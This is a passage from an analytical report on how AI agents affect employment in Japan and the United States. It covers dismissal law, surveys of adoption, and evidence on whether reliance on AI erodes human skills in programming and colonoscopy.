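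Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent. These figures are consistent, since a firm that produces 0.8 per cent more with workers who are each 1.4 per cent more productive needs about 0.6 per cent fewer people. At that rate, an insurer with 1,000 employees would lose seven posts over three years, fewer than the number of employees who leave in a few months. Employees who answered a parallel survey expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 per cent.

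These averages cover countries whose dismissal rules differ widely, and an average near zero may hide some firms that expect to grow and others that expect to shrink considerably. The executives also answered before the latest AI agents were released, and they used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, so they may not be the best judges of its effect on departments such as claims. If their forecasts are roughly right, attrition would absorb the whole change in all four countries, and the people affected would again be those whom firms did not hire.

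### Chinese rulings on dismissal for AI

In December 2025, Beijing's labour bureau published model cases that included a man surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His company switched to automated collection in 2024, closed his department and dismissed him. It relied on Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, which allows dismissal when a major change in objective circumstances makes a contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one. The arbitrators awarded Liu about 790,000 yuan. They reasoned that such a change must be one the company could not foresee or control, such as a relocation forced by events, and that adopting AI was the company's own business decision.

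A court in Hangzhou came to the same view in a case it published in spring 2026. An employee surnamed Zhou supervised the quality of AI-generated answers for 25,000 yuan a month. When software took over the checking, the company offered him another post at 15,000 and dismissed him when he refused. The judges held that replacement by AI did not make his contract impossible to perform, and that the offer, with its 40 per cent pay cut, was unreasonable. In Japan, where pay is tied to the employee rather than the post, a transfer would not normally have reduced his pay.

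The rulings prevent firms from using this article to dismiss workers replaced by AI, but they don't forbid the replacement itself. Another article of the same law, on mass layoffs, lists "major technological innovation" among the permitted grounds, if the firm still has too many people after changing their contracts. It applies to layoffs of 20 or more people, or a tenth of the workforce, and the firm must explain the layoffs to the union or staff 30 days ahead and report to the local labour office. The insurer might lawfully dismiss forty claims checkers this way, but a firm that tried to dismiss only one would lose in court.

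The rulings also don't bind other courts. Chinese judges don't follow precedent as American judges do, and only "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court selects carry formal weight. Model cases from a city bureau or a regional court strongly indicate how local arbitrators will decide. The main consequence for employers is financial. Lawful dismissal usually costs a month's pay for each year of service, and unlawful dismissal costs double, unless the worker asks for the job back and gets it. A clerk with ten years' service would receive twenty months' pay instead of ten. On Coatanlem and Coste's figures, this is close to the British average and well below the German one, so an employer with enough to gain might choose to pay it.

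### Notice and reporting in the United States

American legislators have mostly asked employers for information. In 2025 New York State added a checkbox to its mass-layoff notice form for employers to report whether automation or AI contributed. By early 2026 about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and none had ticked the box, Bloomberg reported. Companies that readily mention AI to investors were evidently more careful on an official form, so their statements to investors and their layoff notices can't both be a reliable guide to why people lost their jobs.

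US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had dismissed because of AI, and how many they had hired or retrained. It would not limit dismissals or give a worker in Zhou's position a claim for compensation.

However, the bill would also require employers to report posts they left unfilled because of AI, so it covers people whom the Chinese rulings and Japan's four tests leave out. Given where the American payroll studies find the losses, this could be the most useful figure in the report. It would also be the hardest to check, because a company can count the people it dismissed but can only estimate how many it would have hired without AI.

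## How fast firms deploy AI agents, and whether employment rules explain the gap

Almost as many Japanese firms as American ones now use generative AI, but far fewer use AI agents or have reorganized their work around AI. Costly dismissals could explain this, since an agent that settles claims might threaten someone's job, while a chatbot that drafts emails does not. Old computer systems, cautious managers and a lack of specialists could also explain it.

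### Any use, company-wide use and agents

News reports often conflate three measures of AI adoption: any use, company-wide use, and use of agents. A firm counts as a user even if only one office has a chatbot write up its meetings. A firm that uses AI company-wide may still use only a chatbot. Agents complete multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, and a firm may use them in only one department.

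Two surveys from early 2026 compare Japan with the United States. The Japanese communications ministry's annual white paper, *情報通信白書* (2026), reports a survey of managers at 515 firms in Japan and 309 each in the United States, Germany and China, all with at least ten employees. PwC Japan's *生成AIに関する実態調査2026 春 6カ国比較* (2026) covers only organisations with sales of 50 billion yen or more. Its respondents were managers involved in introducing generative AI, 932 in Japan and 670 in the United States.

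| Measure | Japan | United States | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI for at least one task | 86.4% | 90.9% | Communications ministry |
| Has a company-wide effort to change the business with generative AI | 21.5% | 35.6% | Communications ministry |
| Has made generative AI a formal part of the department's work | 30% | 65% | PwC Japan |
| Has AI agents or is introducing them | 33% | 59% | PwC Japan |
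| Reports results well above expectations | 9% | 38% | PwC Japan |

The gap between Japan and the United States in the share of firms using generative AI at all has almost closed. A year earlier, the ministry's figures were 55.2 per cent for Japan and 90.6 per cent for the United States. The latest Japanese figure is slightly high because it excludes the 7.4 per cent of respondents who did not know their firm's policy on generative AI. If none of those firms used it, the share would be 80 per cent.

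Much of this use is light. About 70 per cent of the Japanese firms used generative AI for meeting minutes and emails, and about half used it for internal help desks. Far fewer had reorganised a whole process around it, with shares ranging from under 6 per cent in personnel work to just under 12 per cent for help desks.

Figures for company-wide use depend heavily on the question asked. In an August 2026 Reuters poll, 16 per cent of Japanese firms had deployed AI across the company as an integral tool, and about 60 per cent used it in limited ways. Another 18 per cent were undecided about introducing it, and 6 per cent were not considering it. Of the 510 companies contacted, 219 replied, according to Allwork.Space's *Poll Finds Japan's AI Ambitions Outpace Corporate Adoption* (2026). A manager at a wholesaler wrote that the firm used AI company-wide, but only for tasks such as writing documents.

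Reuters did not ask American firms the question, and results from other Japanese surveys differ considerably, even under similar labels. In *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態*, 入谷 (2026) reports that 36 per cent of more than 1,100 firms surveyed in January 2026 can use AI at the level of the business. In the PwC survey, 43 per cent of Japanese respondents said their firm used generative AI, or planned to, without limiting it to particular departments, and only the American share was higher.

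Only 1.9 per cent of Japanese firms had built AI into their core processes in 2024, the lowest share in the G7, according to an OECD estimate cited in *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* by 田村, 山口, 新田 and colleagues (2026), economists at the Daiwa Institute of Research. This measure uses the strictest definition of adoption.

The figures for agents, 33 per cent in Japan and 59 per cent in the United States, include firms that are still introducing them. They also depend on what each respondent calls an agent. Daikin, which makes air conditioners, has a "skilled-worker agent" that checks video from a camera worn by a service engineer and sends an alert to the engineer's phone if a step was missed. The engineer still does the whole repair, so this is augmentation, even though Daikin calls the system an agent.

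### How far to trust the six-country figures

PwC sells advice on introducing AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing Japanese firms that they are behind, but the make-up of its samples is a more serious problem.

| Country | Has agents or is introducing them | Generative AI is a formal part of work | Results well above expectations | Respondents in IT or digital departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
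| United States | 59% | 65% | 38% | 51% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 58% | 32% | 52% |
| China | 48% | 53% | 18% | 26% |
| Germany | 37% | 42% | 17% | 31% |
| South Korea | 36% | 29% | 11% | 22% |
| Japan | 33% | 30% | 9% | 20% |

Countries with more respondents from IT departments generally report more agents. Half of the American respondents worked in IT, compared with a fifth of the Japanese. The Americans were also more senior, and 69 per cent of them were division heads or above, compared with 24 per cent in Japan. An IT director probably knows of more agents than a sales section chief, and may have a higher opinion of them.

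PwC Japan checked whether company size, sales and industry could explain the national differences, and found the same pattern within each group. It reports no such check for respondents' departments or ranks. If, hypothetically, 70 per cent of IT staff and 30 per cent of everyone else reported agents in both countries, the Japanese figure would be 38 per cent and the American one 50 per cent, simply because the American sample has a larger share of IT staff. The true gap is probably smaller than 26 points, but it is unlikely to be zero, since the ministry's separate survey also finds more far-reaching use in the United States.

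Comparing the results also requires care. Bernama's *Japan Ranks Lowest Among Six Nations In Survey On Expectations Of AI*, a report from the Kyodo news agency, describes the 9 per cent as those for whom AI had exceeded expectations. But the questionnaire offered no answer between "well above" expectations and "as expected", so anyone whose results were slightly better than expected had to choose one of the two. In Japan 47 per cent chose "as expected", and in the United States 43 per cent did. Another 13 per cent of the Japanese respondents, but almost no Americans, said their firm had not yet evaluated the results, which explains part of Japan's low score.

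### The case that dismissal rules matter little

People who advise Japanese firms on AI seldom mention dismissal rules. PwC Japan blames poorly organised data, undocumented processes and unambitious goals. 田村 and colleagues point to low spending on reorganisation and training, and to managers who do not expect AI to change much. Douglas Watt, a business strategist in Tokyo, denies that the law is holding firms back and blames a "risk-averse" culture, according to Japan Today's *Japan becomes a testing ground for AI employees*.

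On this view, Japanese firms have good reason to want agents, because they are short of workers and could move displaced clerks to other work. But many lack computer systems that agents can work in, specialists who can connect agents to them, and managers who will let agents act. Relaxing dismissal law would not provide any of these.

The share of Japanese firms using generative AI rose by 31 percentage points in a year when Article 16, which restricts dismissals, did not change. This shows that Japanese managers can adopt AI quickly once they decide to. But it is a weak test of whether dismissal rules slow adoption, because most of the new use did not threaten anyone's job.

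Better evidence comes from within Japan, where large firms are ahead of smaller ones in using generative AI. The custom of lifetime employment and the duty to look for transfers weigh most on large firms, so they should be behind if these constraints held firms back. In the communications ministry's survey, 26.1 per cent of large firms had a company-wide effort to change the business with generative AI, against 11.9 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. Among the smaller firms, 45.6 per cent had no organised effort at all, compared with 18.1 per cent of the large ones. Large firms are probably ahead because they have more money and specialists.

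However, large firms lead in most countries. A fair test would be whether their lead is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but the ministry gives a breakdown by firm size only for Japan. Canton's European regressions suggest that the lead might be smaller in Japan, since national differences within Europe were widest among big firms.

### Labour shortages

A shortage of workers should speed up automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in a 2022 paper on demographics and automation that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more industrial robots. Robots mostly replace middle-aged factory workers, so firms have more reason to buy them as those workers become scarce.

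Japanese firms are behind American ones in using AI on every measure in the first table, although by the same reasoning they should be ahead, since Japan has one of the oldest workforces in the world. They also don't seem to see AI mainly as a way to deal with the staff shortage. In the ministry's survey, 26.8 per cent of Japanese firms expected generative AI to relieve a lack of staff, barely more than the 24.6 per cent of American firms that did.

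One reason may be that generative AI does office work, while Japan's labour shortages are most severe in work such as construction, driving and care. Daiwa's economists estimate that 22 per cent of Japanese workers are in occupations that generative AI could readily replace, mostly clerical ones. They put a further 12 per cent in jobs such as carrying, cleaning and packing, which would need "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the real world. Japan also trails in physical AI, where it should lead if shortages drove adoption. Only 19 per cent of PwC's Japanese respondents had it or were introducing it, the lowest share of the six countries, compared with 53 per cent of the Americans.

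Some staff shortages slow adoption, because a firm needs people who can connect an agent to its records, test it and correct it. In Japan, 17 per cent of respondents said their own staff could build and run most of the firm's generative AI projects, compared with 43 per cent in the United States. Similarly, 80 per cent of companies in the Azusa survey lacked people to redesign a business around digital tools.

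Labour shortages also make dismissal rules matter less. An insurer with vacancies in other offices can move its claims checkers there and avoid the cost of dismissing them. This is a good reason to doubt that the rules explain much of Japan's lag, but it applies only if the checkers can do the vacant jobs. A shortage of data engineers, for example, does not help a 55-year-old who has spent her career checking hospital invoices.

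### Old systems and unwritten work

An agent that settles claims has to read the policy, look up earlier claims, write to the hospital and record the payment. If the insurer kept its records in a 1980s system that accepts only typed entries, and its senior checkers had never written down the exceptions they know, the agent could draft a letter but not complete a claim.

The surveys suggest that many Japanese firms are in this position. Among firms with some organised effort to use generative AI, 24.5 per cent in Japan had trained it on internal data or built a database it could consult, compared with 57.2 per cent in the United States. PwC Japan asked the 177 Japanese respondents with disappointing results to pick up to three main reasons. The most common were data in a form that AI could not easily use (39 per cent), undocumented processes (38 per cent) and a lack of links to live data (36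 per cent).

Managers at MS&AD, one of Japan's largest insurance groups, described similar trouble to PwC. They said AI had worked well for answering staff questions and searching for similar past cases, where the work was routine and the records were good. They found it harder to use on applications with attachments and images, files with personal details that staff had to mask, and work that needed data from several departments, all of which claims offices handle.

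However, this evidence does not rule out dismissal rules as an explanation. A firm that cannot remove posts gains less from agents, so it has less reason to spend money on tidying its data. Neither PwC's list of twelve reasons nor Eurostat's survey of obstacles to AI included the difficulty of cutting or moving staff, so respondents could not choose it.

The employment system may be one reason so much work is undocumented. An employer that hires for a defined post has to write down what the post involves, and when the person leaves, it loses whatever was not written down. A large Japanese company can rely on colleagues who have been there for twenty years, so it may never need a written procedure until it tries to hand the work to software. If so, lifetime employment slows the deployment of agents even in firms that do not want to dismiss anyone, and relaxing Article 16 would not help for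 many years. No study seems to have tested this conjecture.

### Cautious managers

Japanese managers appear more cautious. In the PwC survey, 42 per cent of them expected a generative AI project to show results within a year, compared with 66 per cent of American managers. Among Japanese firms, 44 per cent used or were considering only one AI model, compared with about 10 per cent in the United States. A real estate executive in the Reuters poll said the firm did not know how to use AI.

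Watt offers a legal reason for this caution, unrelated to dismissal. Under Japanese law, a business is responsible for mistakes made by the AI systems it uses, and suppliers generally do not cover their customers' losses. That is a real worry for a tax adviser or an insurer. But American companies are usually liable for their mistakes too, so liability can explain the gap only if Japanese managers fear it more.

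Caution should slow the adoption of every new technology, including those that threaten no jobs. Japanese firms were late to adopt ordinary chatbots, then nearly caught up within a year. They may do the same with agents, since 38 per cent of the Japanese respondents were considering them. If the main obstacles are caution and old systems, the gap in agents should narrow over the next few years as firms replace those systems and see others succeed. The gap should persist if dismissal rules are the main obstacle, especially for work done by regular staff.

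Firms' expectations about staffing give little help in deciding between these explanations. In the ministry's survey, only 10.7 per cent of Japanese firms thought generative AI would make them rethink dismissals, transfers or training, against 25.6 per cent of American firms. A Japanese firm might answer no because it cannot easily dismiss people, or because it uses AI only for meeting minutes and has nothing to rethink. But among PwC's larger firms, 28 per cent of Japanese respondents said AI taking over work was already shifting the structure of employment in their industry, compared with 22 per cent of Americans.

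On current figures, dismissal rules look like a minor reason for Japan's slow start. The firms they constrain most are ahead of other Japanese firms, and the rules hardly affect the uses that have spread fastest. This evidence is a weaker guide to what will happen as agents improve.

### Why agents may strain the two systems differently

Earlier tools saved each worker a little time. If software saves each of the insurer's sixty checkers an hour in an eight-hour day, that frees the equivalent of seven or eight full-time jobs, but no individual job disappears. An insurer in Ohio or Osaka could adjust by not replacing some of the people who leave.

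An agent that handles claims from start to finish saves money in a different way. Suppose it takes over the simpler claims, which fill half of the checkers' time, and makes thirty posts redundant. It costs 15,000 euros a year for each of those posts. An American insurer that dismisses thirty checkers on 60,000 euros a year pays about 1.05 million in restructuring costs, saves 1.35 million a year after paying for the agent, and recovers its money in about nine months. A Japanese insurer that keeps all thirty and finds nothing for them to do is 450,000 euros a year worse off than before it bought the agent. With the earlier tool, keeping everyone cost it only the price of the software.

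Much of the gain from agents therefore depends on removing or redesigning posts, and the two systems are good at different parts of that. For example, a claim may pass through a mailroom, a checking office, a letters office and a payments office. If an agent handles half the claims from start to finish, each office loses half its work but none closes, so the sensible response is to merge the four.

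A large Japanese insurer should find it easier than an American one to recombine the work, because it can usually order the staff of all four offices to move into one and share the remaining work at the same pay. An American insurer that hires people for specific jobs has to write new job descriptions and may have to negotiate with a union. But it should find it easier to cut jobs, because it can dismiss the people it does not need and recruit others.

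Japanese firms show little sign yet of using their advantage. Among firms with an organised effort to use generative AI, 10.4 per cent in Japan had a stated policy on retraining or transferring staff, against 16.7 per cent in the United States, according to Japan's communications ministry. Companies that already transfer staff every spring may see no need for a stated policy.

下林央, the chief technology and information security officer of Japan Tobacco, argued in an interview with PwC Japan that adding AI to existing work does not naturally lead firms to redesign work around it, and that agents can act on their own only if a company fundamentally changes its processes and organisation. PwC's figures are consistent with this view. Among Japanese respondents with results well above expectations, 72 per cent had agents or were introducing them, compared with 21 per cent of disappointed respondents.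 Either could cause the other, since managers who are pleased with AI also buy more of it.

### Agents at work in Japan and the United States

OPTI, a tax advisory firm in Tokyo, uses an "AI employee" called Junior, which the Silicon Valley start-up Kuse launched in Japan in March 2026. Junior works inside the firm's messaging software, researches tax questions, watches for changes in regulation and keeps track of possible clients. It searched years of email, identified dormant business and drafted follow-up messages, which helped win one new contract, according to the company's account in Japan Today. OPTI's founder, Akira Fuchigami, says the firm treats Junior like a new recruit, limiting what it can see and supervising it until it has earned trust.

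One contract is weak evidence, but the case shows how a firm can deploy an agent without triggering dismissal rules. Nobody seems to have been doing the work given to Junior, so no job was at risk.

Gen-AX's telephone system, X-Ghost, comes closer to replacing people. It answers calls at any hour, looks up records and enters changes in the client's systems, while a second AI monitors the conversation and can intervene. The communications ministry describes the system but does not say how many operators it has replaced. Japanese call centres rely heavily on non-regular and outsourced staff, so a company that adopts X-Ghost may have few regular employees to reassign.

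Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast interview that AI agents were handling about half of the company's customer conversations and that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people into sales and other work. If only hundreds moved, most of the 4,000 must have left or lost their jobs, but the company's account does not separate those who left from those who were laid off. Salesforce also sells the agent software, so it has a reason to advertise the savings.

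Salesforce made its reduction in about a year, while Mizuho has allowed ten years for one of similar size. One would expect this difference from their employment systems. But Salesforce is also a software company with modern systems and thousands of engineers, and Mizuho is a bank, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A better comparison would use two offices of the same company. Suppose a multinational insurer has claims offices in Osaka and Ohio that use the same software and report to the same head office. Researchers would need monthly figures from each office on the share of claims that AI agents complete without human help, the number of staff on each type of contract, and the number who transfer, resign or lose their jobs.

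If both offices hand claims to AI agents at the same pace but only the Ohio office shrinks quickly, employment rules affect jobs but not adoption. If Osaka starts later, the cause might be the rules, local managers, or software that works less well in Japanese. Dismissal rules are the likely cause if, within the Osaka office, AI agents take over temporary agency workers' claims well before equally simple claims handled by regular staff.

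Foreign-owned companies in Japan could provide a second test. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found in 2012 that American-owned businesses in Britain got more out of computers than other businesses operating under the same laws, and traced much of the difference to how the American-owned businesses hired, promoted and rewarded people. If American subsidiaries in Tokyo use agents about as much as their parent companies, Japanese law cannot be much of an obstacle. The test is flawed because these subsidiaries often recruit in mid-career for specific posts, and Japanese courts are more willing to let such employers dismiss people.

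An easier step would be for PwC and Eurostat to add the difficulty of removing or reassigning staff to the lists of obstacles in their surveys of firms.

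## What happens to human expertise

A firm that hands work to AI still needs some people who can do the work, or at least judge whether the AI has done it well. It can lose this expertise in three ways. Experienced people may leave, juniors may never get the training that would have made them experts, and people who stay may get out of practice because AI now does their work. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, an insurer could keep all sixty of its claims checkers and find after five years that few could settle a difficult claim unaided.

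### Which losses each system prevents

Lifetime employment helps firms keep experienced staff. A large Japanese insurer can't easily dismiss its checkers, and they have little reason to resign. But profitable Japanese companies now pay people in their fifties, who have the most experience, to leave. Under at-will employment, an American insurer can dismiss its best-paid checkers when it adopts the software, and a competitor can hire away the ones it meant to keep.

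Neither system requires firms to hire and train beginners. Large Japanese companies do so by custom, and some firms in both countries are now hiring fewer of them.

Neither lifetime employment nor the American system prevents workers from losing skills they no longer practice, and lifetime employment may hide the loss. If an insurer with lifetime employment moves a claims checker to sales, its personnel records still show her twenty years of claims experience. An American insurer that dismissed her would know it had lost her knowledge.

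### A firm with 100 experts

An invented example compares the effects of losing experienced people and not training new ones. A firm has 100 experts. Each year five retire, and five juniors who have completed ten years of training replace them.

Suppose the firm pays its 20 oldest experts to leave, reducing the number of experts to 80. Those 20 would have retired over the next four years anyway, so nobody retires during that time, while five juniors qualify each year. After four years the firm is back to 100 experts.

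Suppose a firm hires five juniors a year to replace the five experts who retire, and each junior takes ten years to qualify. If the firm halves its intake, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, because everyone who will qualify in that time is already in training. After that, only two or three juniors qualify each year to replace the five experts who retire.

| Years after the decision | Experts if the oldest 20 leave | Experts if the firm halves its junior intake |
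|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 75 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 |

The number of missing experts settles at 50, because by then the people retiring come from the smaller intakes. If one expert missing for one year is an expert-year, the firm loses 50 expert-years in total to the early retirements. It loses about 475 to the smaller intakes over the first thirty years, and another 50 every year after that.

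The smaller intake is also much harder to reverse. If managers notice the decline in year 15, when 87 or 88 experts remain, and restore the old intake at once, the number still falls to 62 or 63 because new recruits need ten years to qualify. It does not return to 100 until year 45, unless the firm trains more people than it used to.

The example assumes that the firm will always need 100 experts. If AI permanently halves that need, halving the intake is the right decision, and a firm that kept recruiting at the old rate would end up with 50 experts too many. But managers have to decide now how many experts they will need in ten to thirty years, and nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. Halving is also a bigger cut than most firms have made. A cut of 8 per cent, about the size of the gap in junior employment at American firms that have adopted AI, would leave the firm with 92 experts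 after thirty years.

Headcount also understates what the firm loses when its oldest experts leave, because they may be the ones who teach the juniors. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds a model in which beginners learn tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down, by working beside experts. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can lower growth and welfare later if it moves beginners away from the best experts, even when firms employ as many beginners as before. The insurer could therefore keep recruiting and still lose knowledge if an agent took over the simple claims that new checkers used to work through beside a senior colleague. The result is theoretical, and Ide does not estimate the size of the effect in practice.

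*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, a 2026 essay, argues that earlier technologies such as cash machines and office software took over particular tasks but left other ways into the occupation, whereas AI is often aimed at the work that beginners learn from. The essay notes that the labour-market research it relies on does not isolate junior software jobs. Beginners might also learn faster with AI by starting on harder work sooner.

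### Whether people learn when AI helps them

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a code library new to them. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

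The programmers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the research. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17 but still large. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The programmers with the assistant took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, which was not a significant difference.

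Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with the assistant by how they used it.

| What the programmers did | Number | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then let AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
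| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Programmers who asked the AI to explain things scored about as well as those who worked alone. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better ones may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents require even less thought from the user.

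An employer could ask juniors to practise without AI, but this may be hard to enforce. In the first trial run of the experiment, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did so despite a clearer warning.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who used AI scored 89 per cent on a coding task, and 26 who did not scored 69 per cent. Two days later, the AI users scored 39 per cent on recall of their work, and the others scored 52 per cent. This measured memory of their own code, however, which is narrower than the ability to program. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, before and after a phase in which they could ask it for help. They asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who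 asked did worse once it was gone.

The wider evidence is less clear. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 studies of programming. AI raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations. Its average effect on learning, as measured by exams, was a gain of 0.14, but the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47, so the true effect may be zero. We would expect an average near zero if some students use AI to avoid the work and others use it to understand the work.

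*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper attributes this difference to the qualifying process, which it says screens out people who use AI in place of their own practice. However, users chose whether to use AI, and those who relied on it may have been losing interest anyway.

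None of these studies followed employees for years, which is the timescale that matters for the firm with 100 experts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Usage data from AI products are vast but mostly record people using skills they already have. A firm has the same problem, because its output figures can look excellent while its juniors learn very little.

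### Whether experienced people lose practice

The best-known evidence on experienced people comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The paper compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

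Before they started using AI, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off.

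But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations as before. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

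The detection rate with AI switched on also fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. It was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that the doctors had got worse and that AI compensated for only part of the loss. It's just as possible that the new patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were rushed, either of which would have lowered both rates without any loss of skill.

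*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two larger studies did not find deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

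| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse without it than at the start. The experienced doctors barely changed. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small effect on them.

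Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study makes this less convincing. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years, so doctors kept using it throughout. Their detection rate in the other rooms did not fall, and those who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study included 53 doctors and was not randomised. The doctors may also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss of skill.

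AI may even help beginners in endoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations than those who had trained without it, though they compared only six people.

The Polish result is therefore cause for concern, but other researchers have not confirmed it. All the doctors in these studies also kept examining every patient themselves, with the software only pointing things out on the screen, so they never stopped practising. When an agent settles a claim from start to finish, the person checking its work gets no practice in settling claims. We can't tell from the colonoscopy studies how quickly she would lose her skill, but she seems likely to lose more of it than the doctors did.

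### Whether lifetime employment keeps the right knowledge

Large Japanese companies move people between departments, so they end up with many generalists. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan* recommends that these companies offer more specialist careers in defined jobs. A generalist knows how the company's departments fit together, which is useful when an AI agent's decision in one office causes trouble in another. But a generalist may not know enough about, say, hospital invoices to see that an agent has misread one.

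Redeployment adds to the problem. Suppose the insurer moves forty of its sixty checkers to sales and lets agents handle the simpler claims. Five years later, the forty have not settled a claim since they moved, and the policies and billing rules have changed. The company has kept its promise to them, but they have lost much of their skill. Unlike an American insurer, though, it can still ask them about an old case or transfer a few of them back.

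AI may make rotation look more successful than it is, because it lets a newcomer to a department do a passable job on the first day. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without technical training to do data science, but only while they had access to it. Something similar may be true of the non-engineers at J, the Japanese technology company, who now write programs with AI. Iwatsuki concludes from that case that every workplace needs someone who understands the task and can teach it.

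Specialist careers would help, but job-type staff have weaker protection against dismissal. A claims specialist would understand the agent's work better than a generalist, but would also be easier to dismiss once the agent could do the specialist's job.

A firm that employs people at will does not have to keep every kind of knowledge, because it can hire people with the knowledge it lacks. This is particularly useful for skills that no one in the firm has ever had, but it works only if somebody else has trained the experts. In a market of ten insurers, each like the firm with 100 experts, one that halved its junior intake could make up the shortfall by hiring from the other nine, which would still be training 45 people a year between them. If all ten halved their intake, there would be 500 experts instead of 1,000 after thirty years, and the insurers could only bid them away from one another.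 Higher pay would attract more people to the work, but they would still need ten years to learn it.

### Firms that cut staff for AI and hired again

Some companies have already had to rehire for skills they had given up. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* cites a survey in which 32 per cent of US hiring managers had cut a role mainly because of AI and later hired for the same or a similar one. The share of cuts reversed could be lower, since a manager who cut twenty posts and refilled one would count. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports on data from the workforce software company Visier covering 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, in which about 5.3 per cent of people laid off for any reason returned to the same employer.

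Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI chatbot, then cancelled the redundancies within weeks because calls had gone up. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the bank had wanted the chatbot to take simple requests so that staff could deal with harder ones. The bank lacked people to answer the phone, and it reversed its decision too soon to lose much expertise.

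The Swedish payments company Klarna stopped hiring in favour of AI (Fortune, 2024). The following year it began recruiting people for customer service again because quality had suffered, but it used freelancers and still did not replace employees who left (Fortune, 2025). The freelancers could talk to customers but did not necessarily know the company well.

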